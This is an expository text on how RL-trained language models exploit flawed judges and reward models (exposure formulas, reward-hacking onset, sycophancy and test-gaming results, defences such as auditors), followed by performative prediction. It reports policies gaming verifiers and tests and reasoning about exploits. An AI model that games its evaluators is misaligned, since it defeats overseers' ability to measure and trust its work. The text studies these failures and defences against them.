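Adding ordinary data doesn't reliably help. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier, its precision and recall rose, but so did the share of answers it accepted because of a false claim to correctness, from 21.7% to 35.0%. The cause is uncertain, because the fine-tuned verifier also saw the original question in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question cut Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

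Some errors are in the labels themselves. If the people or models who supply the judgements prefer confident answers to correct ones, an evaluator trained on unlimited data will learn that preference exactly. More data also does not correct a poorly chosen scoring rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics with a strong judge did not show the growing error seen with a weak one. Even so, judges who compared the outputs without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Researchers who study tests call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a score reflects the quality it is supposed to represent. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat it in *EvalSafetyGap* as a problem that benchmarks and reward signals share.

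### Combining several evaluators

Using several evaluators can remove errors that more data leaves in place, but only if the evaluators make different mistakes. Even then, the result depends on how their verdicts are combined. Suppose three judges each accept an empty answer on 60% of problems, independently of one another. A majority vote accepts it on 65% of problems, and with nine judges on 73%, because voting amplifies the verdict each judge is more likely to give. If each judge accepts it on only 10% of problems, a majority vote of three accepts it on 3%.

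Requiring all three judges to accept an answer would cut the 60% to 22%, but the panel would also reject more correct answers. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, again independently, the panel rejects 14% of them.

Asking the same judge several times is less useful, because it has the same flaws each time. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. The average false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment changed the prompt and the number of votes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

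Different judges share many errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the average correlation between the errors of nine language model judges as 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, for k judges with correlation ρ:

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ).

With a correlation of 0.39, the panel of nine judges is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. About half of these shared mistakes came from the judges applying the label "contradiction" too readily.

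Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take improper shortcuts, used two language models from different companies to judge each run, and the two agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases. The two models agreed on 23 of these, and their verdict matched the human label in 18.

Evaluators of different types may share fewer errors. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 14% of correct ones because of unfamiliar formats. Verifier models recover many of these. The combined checker accepted an answer if either part did, so it could still accept the symbols and gibberish that the verifier wrongly accepted. The combination raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3 when it used a verifier that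 the policy did not exploit. With a verifier that the policy did exploit, the best score was 55.6, reached before the collapse.

Gupta and Joshi found that statistical methods for combining correlated judges gave mixed results. One method neutralised two known empty answers, but in another study, combining the judges statistically closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study trained a policy against the combined judges.

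## How many scores a policy needs to exploit a learned evaluator

To exploit an evaluator's mistake, a policy has to produce an output that triggers the mistake and receive the undeserved score, usually many times. The number of scores this takes has little to do with the number needed to overfit a holdout set, which depends on the set's size. In the coin-flip attack, 1,000 exact scores produce a false gain of ten points on 10,000 test items but only three on 100,000. If a judge accepts a curly bracket as a correct answer, adding problems doesn't fix the mistake. The number of scores needed to exploit it depends on how often the policy writes the bracket and how often the judge accepts it.

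### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues turned this into a prediction that a developer can make before training. A policy's **propensity** for a pattern is the share of its answers that consist of that pattern. The judge's **false-positive rate** is the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as correct. For a training step with N answers, the **exposure** of the pattern is

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate,

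which is the expected number of rewarded responses per step at the start of training. If the starting policy gives a certain empty answer 2% of the time, the judge accepts it 60% of the time, and each step has 256 answers, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3. At that rate, 300 rewarded responses would take 100 steps and 25,600 scores. The real number is smaller, because each reward makes the pattern more common.

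The experiments testing this prediction used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, seven judges and 14 patterns, most of them empty or manipulative answers. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2.

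Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate alone in predicting whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 core runs, the exploited one has the higher exposure 97.4% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time.

By the time exploitation began, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses for the pattern. Exploitation began at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure, or about step 90 in the example above. One later run had similar values to the example, with a propensity of 2.1%, an acceptance rate of 61% and a predicted onset at step 82. Exploitation began at step 60, after about 15,000 scored answers. That run was one of six in which only two patterns competed, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. Exposure correctly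 predicted the winner in all six, although exploitation always began earlier than the formula predicted.

The researchers planted these patterns in the policy by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% for each pattern. In the main runs, the replacements made up about a quarter of the examples. Three runs without replacements, against the most vulnerable judge, showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Before fine-tuning, all 14 patterns together were so rare that their exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every one. The experiment therefore shows which mistake a policy finds first when it could find several, but gives little evidence of how often a policy could find one in ordinary training. It can happen, since Zhao and colleagues discovered their judge's flaw when a training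 run collapsed.

### Why exploitation began only on hard problems

All the exploitation occurred on problems that the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it solved five to seven times in eight, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation.

The training method explains much of this. Lyu and colleagues used **group relative policy optimisation** (GRPO), which has the policy answer the same problem several times, here eight, and compares the scores within the group. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

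√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

An accepted answer's advantage is 2.5 when the judge accepts only one answer out of eight, and 0.7 when it accepts five. On average, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

Training reinforces a pattern only if it also scores better than the policy's other answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. A pattern that judges accept 60% of the time is far above average on hard problems but slightly below average on easy ones, where training discourages it. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

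The same comparison explains why one exploit can replace another. Once a pattern fills most of each group, the group's average rises to that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In three of the four later runs where the pattern that won first had the lower false-positive rate, the other pattern had taken over by step 300, so exposure at the start predicts only the first exploit.

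### What else changes the timing

Exposure is useful for comparing patterns within one run, but it is a weaker guide to timing across runs with different settings. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a known loophole in the tests. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers used the loophole. Policies that used the loophole more often at the start of training did not always reach onset sooner.

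Exploitation began earlier when the policy wrote more answers per problem, which gave it more chances to find a rare exploit. It also began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves hard problems until late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with the exploit. This fits Lyu and colleagues' findings about difficulty.

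Chance also affects the onset of exploitation. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the median onset for a larger model under eight unseen settings. Its average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs with exactly those settings. They then used the simulator to pick four orderings of the training problems, which delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings.

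*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in judges that grade against a rubric, and found that the onset of hacking varied widely from one bias to another. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looked for warning signs before onset. There, the policy could assess whether its own answers were correct from about step 27, recognised the evaluator as separate from the real goal from about step 47, and reasoned about exploits from about step 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164, so a developer who read the policy's reasoning might have had about 60 steps of warning.

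### How far a policy can move before quality falls

A developer can count the rewarded responses that show a pattern only if they already know the pattern. The errors of a learned reward model are often harder to name because they are spread over features such as length and tone. Gao and colleagues therefore measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They used the **KL divergence**, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's outputs. If the new policy always gives an answer to which the old policy assigned a probability of one in a thousand, the KL divergence is the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

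They compared reinforcement learning with **best-of-n sampling**, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers to each prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates and 10 nats for 60,000. The formula is exact when no two answers tie, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes it as an upper bound.

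The reward model that stood in for the true goal had 6 billion parameters, and it labelled the training data for smaller ones with 3 million to 3 billion. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves described the true gain in quality:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve, chosen using data for up to 1,000 candidates, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

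Under the best-of-n curve, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The divergence grows only with log n, so if quality peaked at 100 candidates, the gain would not disappear until about five million.

Reinforcement learning loses all its gains much sooner. Its curve returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times the distance d at which it peaks, and Gao and colleagues found that d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the curve holds that far out, a run that peaks at step 100 will be back at its starting level by about step 270.

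The two methods can't be compared by KL divergence alone, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the learned reward model's score, the methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in true quality.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fell smoothly with the logarithm of their size. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more comparisons beyond that. Four passes over the same data worked no better than one. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and exploited the reward model by about the same amount.

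Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how data size affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They proved that a policy at a KL divergence of at most K, with a reward model trained on M comparisons, can improve true quality by at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the possible answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The highest of m independent draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Moving K nats away from a policy that knows nothing about quality is like picking the best of e^K answers, and M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. The smaller of e^K and 2M limits the gain.

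This confirms the early square-root rise that Gao and colleagues measured, and gives a developer a stopping point. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the data support a distance of about 8.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 16,000 candidates. Optimising further can't raise the bound and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. Log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, but √M fit far worse, at 0.803. Over this range, the 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%.

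Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to a result about adaptive data analysis. In 2016, Daniel Russo and James Zou showed that when an analyst selects one of many noisy measurements, the expected error of the selected measurement is at most σ√(2I), where I is the information the selection carries about the noise. The same inequality limits how far selection can mislead an analyst and how far it can improve a policy.

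### Seeing the gradient as well as the score

All the policies so far were trained with **score-only access**. The training procedure received the score of each output, but not how the score would have changed if the output had been slightly different. Reinforcement learning computes the gradient of the policy's own probabilities, not of the evaluator. With **gradient access**, the procedure also receives the evaluator's gradient, which measures how the score changes with each detail of the output.

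If an output consists of d numbers, estimating the gradient from exact scores takes d + 1 scores, one for the original output and one for each number changed slightly on its own. An image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours has 786,432 numbers, so it needs 786,433 scores. Anyone who has the evaluator's parameters can compute the same gradient in one pass, with a few times the computation needed for a single score.

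Cleverer methods that use only scores don't, in general, close the gap with methods that use gradients. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for convex functions, which have a single valley. Finding a point within ε of the minimum in d dimensions takes about d·min{d, 1/ε²} exact scores, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas a method with gradients needs about 1/ε² gradients. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 100,000 scores compared with 100 gradients.

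Noise makes scores even less useful. According to *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013), a method that gets one noisy score per round needs on the order of d²/ε² rounds, or 100 million in the same example. Learned evaluators are not convex, so these figures indicate only how the number of scores needed scales with d and ε.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) compared training an image generator on an evaluator's scores with training it on the evaluator's gradient. The evaluator was a model that rates the beauty of a picture from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning from scores reached 7.4 after 50,000 queries. Training with the gradient maximised the score more than 200 times faster. The pictures improved at first, but then the generator collapsed to very similar high-scoring images. *Large-scale Reinforcement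 Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a related failure, in which a gradient-based method raised the score quickly but filled the images with excessive detail and noise.

Reinforcement learning needed far fewer scores than a full gradient estimate because it started from a generator that already produced plausible pictures. Similarly, a policy that already writes the curly bracket now and then needs a few hundred rewards to learn to exploit it, however many other outputs are possible. The number of scores grows with the dimension when the policy has to search for an exploit it doesn't yet produce. Because words can't change by small amounts, a gradient for text can only suggest replacements, which the search then has to score.

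A query budget also doesn't limit someone who has the evaluator's parameters. They can score any number of outputs on their own computers, follow the gradient and submit only the final result, so the owner sees a single query. All seven judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments are open models that anyone can run this way.

The guarantee on sampling error still holds when the policy has access to the evaluator's parameters, because they contain no information about which items are in the holdout set unless the evaluator trained on them. However, private computation can increase the evaluator bias as far as the scale allows.

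### What a privately trained evaluator protects

Developers can also train the evaluator with differential privacy, which protects the people whose judgements it learned from. But a policy can still exploit any preference that most of them share, because the evaluator learns it whether or not any one person takes part.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, make only the learning of the reward model private and derive the policy from the result. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the policy can query the reward model without limit and without revealing more about the people behind the data. Unlimited queries also let the policy find the reward model's errors. Privacy adds an error term too, so the reward model may have more errors to find.

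Noise in the selection step limits exploitation. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds random noise to each reward score before choosing the best of n candidates. If the reward model's errors are normal with standard deviation s, the average error of the selected answer keeps growing with n under plain best-of-n, but levels off at s²/σ with noise of scale σ. In experiments on mathematics and general knowledge questions, plain best-of-n got worse beyond a certain number of candidates, while the noisy versions did not.

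In the numerical example, s is 0.35, and noise of about 0.25 suits both privacy and quality. The error then levels off at 0.49, or 1.4 standard deviations, the same as choosing the best of eight candidates would produce if the scores were pure error. The noise sets this limit, and privacy affects it only through the amount of noise required. A reward model trained on more people's judgements usually depends less on each of them, so the same privacy guarantee requires less noise and allows more exploitation.

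### Limiting, hiding and retraining the evaluator

Stopping training early is the simplest way to limit how many scores a policy can use. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to the reward, but Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping, because true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. Any such limit also restricts real improvement, because the policy needs rewards to learn correct answers too.

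Hiding the evaluator's parameters removes the policy's access to the gradient but not to the scores. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policies saw only whether the judge had accepted an answer. Adding random noise to the verdicts does little against a mistake that recurs hundreds of times. If a judge accepts an exploit 60% of the time and other answers 20% of the time, reversing 40% of its verdicts at random makes these rates 52% and 44%. The policy learns more slowly, but the exploit is still accepted more often than other answers.

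*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences in three settings where reinforcement learning teaches bad habits: agreeing with users against the facts (sycophancy), padding answers, and passing visible tests without solving the programming problem (gaming). One defence averaged several reward models. Another trained a "hacker" policy to find exploits, then retrained the reward model once on them.

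Their own method trains an auditor alongside the hacker. The auditor learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations and then reduces the reward for suspicious answers throughout training. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

| Defence | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Gaming | Helpfulness score | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
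| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 | 31.6% |
| None | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 70.1 | 34.8% |
| Several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 66.9 | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained once | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 | 38.4% |

Reinforcement learning without a defence raised gaming by 53 points. The KL penalty prevented about a quarter of that increase, one round of retraining almost half, and the auditor almost three quarters. The auditor also reduced helpfulness the least. However, it requires access to the reward model's activations, and Beigi and colleagues kept the reward model frozen throughout.

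Blocking one exploit may not protect an evaluator for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the exploited pattern blocked, and a replacement exploit took hold only 10 steps (about 2,600 scores) later than the original had in one run and 20 steps (about 5,100 scores) later in the other.

Developers can instead retrain the reward model at intervals, on fresh judgements of the current policy's outputs. Under the reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues, splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds adds β·d·log k to the final quality, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Splitting the run doesn't change the part of the error described by α. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The data rule of Aouad and colleagues doesn't cover this case,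 because it assumes that the developer chose the comparisons in advance.

The assumption that β is constant is doubtful, because the policy and the evaluator shape each other. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated adaptation often leaves the two with shared blind spots instead of removing them. The auditor faces a similar risk. Beigi and colleagues froze it while training the final policy because it had already faced a hacker trying to evade it, but it still mistook 5% to 9% of exploits for genuine answers. If those mistakes cluster around one kind of answer, that kind has its own exposure, and the policy could find it in a longer training run.

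## Policies that change the population they are tested on

A navigation app finds that a side road is the fastest way home from a concert and recommends it to everyone. The forecast is accurate while the road is empty, but thousands of drivers follow the recommendation and the road jams.

Predictions that influence what they predict are **performative**. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a theory of them. Acting on a forecast can make it wrong, as when drivers avoid a road that is predicted to be busy, or it can make the forecast come true. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

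Economists had studied the problem much earlier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a public forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

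### A side road in numbers

Suppose the app sends θ thousand cars an hour down the side road, and each car saves z minutes. The developers also count a cost of θ²/2 for noise and wear, so their loss, which they want to be as low as possible, is

ℓ(z; θ) = θ²/2 − zθ.

Without the app's traffic, the side road saves a minute on average. Every thousand cars the app sends there reduce the saving by 15 seconds, so when it sends θ thousand cars, the saving z has a mean of 1 − 0.25θ minutes. A loss of −0.5 is a net gain of 500 minutes an hour.

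The developers measure the road before the launch, at θ = 0, with an infinite holdout set, and find an average saving of exactly one minute. They therefore predict a loss of θ²/2 − θ, which is lowest at θ = 1, where it is −0.5. When they launch the app with θ = 1, the saving falls to 0.75 minutes and the loss in use is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the app delivers half of the predicted gain.

An infinite sample has no sampling error, and the loss measures what the developers care about, so in the three-part split of the error, the whole miss of 0.25 is shift. If single journeys vary with a standard deviation of one minute, 10,000 measurements estimate the pre-launch loss to within about 0.02 and a million to within 0.002, but both estimates centre on −0.5. Differential privacy doesn't help either, because it keeps answers accurate for the road before the launch, and the developers need to know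 about a road with a thousand more cars.

### Stable and optimal policies

Perdomo and colleagues treat the population as a function of the policy. Their **distribution map** D(θ) assigns to each policy θ its induced distribution. The **performative risk** is the policy's average loss on that distribution:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

For the side road, PR(θ) = θ²/2 − (1 − 0.25θ)θ = 0.75θ² − θ.

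A policy is **performatively optimal** if no other policy has a lower performative risk. A policy is **performatively stable** if no other policy has a lower average loss on the distribution that this policy induces. Developers who deploy a stable policy, collect new data and retrain will get the same policy.

On the side road, the performative risk is lowest at θ = 2/3. Deploying θ produces an average saving of 1 − 0.25θ, and the best response to that saving is to send 1 − 0.25θ thousand cars. The policy is stable when this best response equals θ, which happens at θ = 0.8.

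| Policy | θ | Loss predicted before the launch | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the original holdout set | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Stable | 0.8 | −0.48 | −0.32 |
| Optimal | 0.667 | −0.444 | −0.333 |

The optimal policy, θ = 0.667, doesn't look optimal to the people who deploy it. They measure an average saving of 0.833 minutes. Based on these data, θ = 0.833 looks better, but switching to it raises the loss to −0.3125.

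A stable forecast can still be inaccurate. Suppose that publishing a forecast of p makes an event happen with probability p. Every forecast is then stable, because the event happens at the rate forecast. A forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, the highest possible in this example, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would always be right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a general version of this result, in which a predictor passes demanding calibration tests on the outcomes it causes and still has the highest possible performative risk.

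### When retraining converges

Retraining is the usual response to a changed population. On the side road, retraining on data collected at θ = 1 gives θ = 0.75, retraining on data collected at 0.75 gives 0.8125, and the next round gives 0.797. Each round cuts the distance to the stable policy to a quarter of what it was.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the population reacts weakly enough. Their theorem uses three quantities:

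- **Sensitivity (ε).** If two policies are a distance d apart, their induced distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
- **Strong convexity (γ).** As a function of θ, the loss curves upwards at least as strongly as γθ²/2 does.
- **Smoothness (β).** Moving an example z or the parameters θ by a distance d changes the gradient of the loss by at most βd.

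If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable policy θ_PS, and after k rounds

‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k · ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

The proof compares what retraining does to two deployed policies a distance d apart:

1. Their induced distributions are at most εd apart.
2. At any fixed θ, the gradient of the average loss therefore differs by at most βεd between these distributions.
3. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow at a rate of at least γ with distance from the minimum. A difference of βεd can therefore move the minimum by at most βεd/γ.

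Retraining thus turns policies that are d apart into policies that are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below one, retraining leaves exactly one policy unchanged, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. For the side road, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25, which gives the factor of a quarter.

If the saving instead falls by 1.5 minutes for every thousand cars, the sensitivity exceeds γ/β. The stable policy is θ = 0.4, but retraining from 0 gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, each further from 0.4 than the last. (A negative θ means taking cars off the road.) An additional penalty of θ²/2 raises the strong convexity to 2, and retraining then converges to about 0.286, where the original loss is −0.122, close to the optimum of −0.125.

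Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is yθ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ, with ε positive. The loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at −1 when y is positive and at 1 when y is negative. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

Neural networks generally violate the convexity condition. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the theorem that measures sensitivity and convexity in terms of a model's outputs instead of its parameters. Common losses meet this version's convexity condition much more easily. For other non-convex losses, existing proofs show only that retraining by gradient steps reaches a point where the gradient is small.

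### How far a stable policy can be from the best one

A short argument bounds the distance d between a stable policy and an optimal one. On the stable policy's own distribution, the optimal policy's loss is higher by at least γd²/2, because of strong convexity. The optimal policy has to make up for this through the change in distribution that it causes. That change can lower its loss by at most L·ε·d, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with z. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, or

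d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

For θ between 0 and 1 on the side road, L is 1 and the bound is 0.5. The actual distance is 0.133.

The bound can be too loose to be useful when an effect reinforces itself. For example, a platform might promote a type of video, and viewers might come to like what they see. Suppose the mean of z is 1 + 0.75θ, with θ between 0 and 10. The sensitivity of 0.75 is below 1, so retraining converges to θ = 4, where the loss is −8. But the performative risk is −0.25θ² − θ, which keeps falling until θ = 10, where it is −35. Since L is 10, the bound is 15, which exceeds the whole range of θ.

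In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, a developer can lower the performative risk by **learning**, which means finding a policy that suits current conditions, or by **steering**, which means changing those conditions to favour the policy. The platform gains most by steering viewers. Whether viewers also gain depends on whether the loss measures their interests.

### What a fresh sample still guarantees

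After a launch, the developers can draw a new holdout set from the current induced distribution. The guarantees on sampling error hold for that distribution as long as the policy behaves the same when sampled as it does otherwise. At θ = 1, the new sample gives the correct loss, about −0.25. With a mechanism such as Thresholdout, the developers can also reuse the sample for many adaptive queries, including whether the current policy is stable.

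The new sample does not validate any other policy. At θ = 1 the average saving is 0.75 minutes, so the predicted loss for θ = 0.75 is −0.281. If the developers switch to θ = 0.75, the saving rises and the actual loss is −0.328. To check whether a policy is optimal, they would need to know how the population would respond to policies that nobody has deployed.

If the developers know the sensitivity, they can extend the guarantee to nearby policies by widening the margin of error by L·ε times the distance. Moving from 1 to 0.75 adds 0.0625, which covers the actual error of 0.047. A holdout set can stay useful through a series of small changes, but its margin widens with each step away from the policy that produced it.

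The measured loss also depends on when the sample is drawn. Suppose 20% of the remaining adjustment to θ = 1 happens each week. After one week the average saving is still 0.95 minutes, and a fresh sample gives a loss of −0.45. A fresh sample after ten weeks gives −0.277. Both samples are accurate for the day they are drawn, but only the later one is close to the long-run loss of −0.25.

Small trials can mislead in a similar way. If the app first sends only ten cars an hour down the side road, each saves 59.9 seconds, but at full scale each saves 45 seconds. A trial on a fraction of users predicts the effect of a launch only if users don't affect one another.

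A score can also improve because the policy drives difficult cases away. Suppose an assistant solves 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and half of all requests are hard, so it solves 65% overall. If enough people with hard requests stop using it that only 20% of requests are hard, its success rate rises to 80%. A fresh sample would give an accurate estimate of that rate, although the assistant has not improved at either kind of request.

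*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a more serious case. A model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The prediction then counts as correct. Retraining on such cases makes the model overestimate the risk for similar patients.

The size of these effects depends on a policy's reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the degree to which a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithms **performative power**. In one experiment they cite, consistently ranking a search result lower distorted traffic to the top position by as much as 66%. From this figure and some assumptions about where a website's visitors come from, they estimate that a dominant search engine could influence about 30% of a competitor's traffic.

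### Searching for the optimal policy

One way to search for the optimal policy is to deploy slightly different policies, measure each one's loss in use, and move in the direction that lowers it. This method doesn't require knowing the distribution map, but it can get stuck at a poor policy if the performative risk has several local minima, which can happen even when the loss has only one.

A method by Meena Jagadeesan and others searches more widely. After each deployment, the developer sees the whole induced distribution and can calculate every other policy's loss on it. The sensitivity bound limits how far each calculated loss can be from the loss that policy would have if deployed, so the developer can rule out some bad policies without trying them. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the average excess loss over T deployments falls roughly like T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the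 number of parameters. Halving the excess takes eight times as many deployments when d = 1 and about 4,000 times as many when d = 10.

Fitting a model of the distribution map takes far fewer deployments if the model is right. For the side road, the developers could deploy θ = 0 and θ = 1, measure the average savings of 1 and 0.75, and draw a straight line between them. With 10,000 journeys at each setting, the line typically gives the optimal θ to within about 0.01, an error that adds less than 0.0001 to the loss.

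More journeys don't help if the true relationship isn't a straight line. Suppose the saving drops to 0.75 minutes as soon as a few cars arrive and then stays there. The two measurements are the same as before, so the fitted line again gives θ = 0.667 and a predicted loss of −0.333, but the loss in use is −0.278. In 2024, Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic proved more generally that the excess risk is at most the sum of a term for the error in the model, which more data cannot reduce, and a term that shrinks like 1/√n. When data are scarce, even a somewhat wrong model can do better than a search without one.

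The data also have to come from sufficiently varied predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases where a prediction changes only the outcome for the person concerned. For example, a school may give extra help to a student whom a model considers likely to drop out. The developer can record each prediction and use it as an additional input when learning to predict outcomes. But if one deterministic model made all the predictions, students with the same records always received the same prediction, and the developer may be unable to separate the effect of the records from the effect of the prediction. Adding some randomness to the predictions solves this, but makes them less accurate for some students.

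Even retraining towards a stable policy can require a lot of data. The original finite-sample theorem requires a number of examples per round that grows like (1/(εr))^m, where m is the number of dimensions of the data and r is the desired accuracy. For ten dimensions and εr = 0.1, that is ten billion examples per round. Later work proved that one example per deployment can be enough if the training steps shrink at the right rate. The expected squared distance to the stable policy then falls in proportion to one over the number of deployments. Collecting more examples before each deployment means fewer deployments but more examples in total.

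### People who adapt to a classifier

In **strategic classification**, people change their own data to get a better decision, unlike the drivers on the side road, who don't try to influence the app. Each person starts with features x and changes them to the x′ that maximises the benefit of the classifier's decision minus the cost of the change. The distribution of the population after these changes is called the induced distribution.

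Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with an honest credit score of at least 50. Applicants can inflate their scores by up to 10 points, and will do so to get a loan, without becoming more likely to repay. A cutoff of 50 then admits people with honest scores as low as 40. Raising the cutoff to 60 corrects this, because exactly those with an honest score of at least 50 can reach it.

The higher cutoff is the performative optimum and also what game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the bank moves first and anticipates the applicants' best response. But applicants with honest scores between 50 and 60 now have to inflate their scores to get loans that the bank wants to give them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that optimal rules derived from this standard model impose the greatest burden of this kind within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour.

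Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data to simulate a lender that repeatedly retrained a classifier while applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, and diverged when they were easy enough to change.

In the simulation, the changes never affect whether someone repays. In reality, an applicant who takes a better-paid job improves both the score and the chance of repayment. A bank that treats every change as gaming would penalise people for becoming better borrowers.

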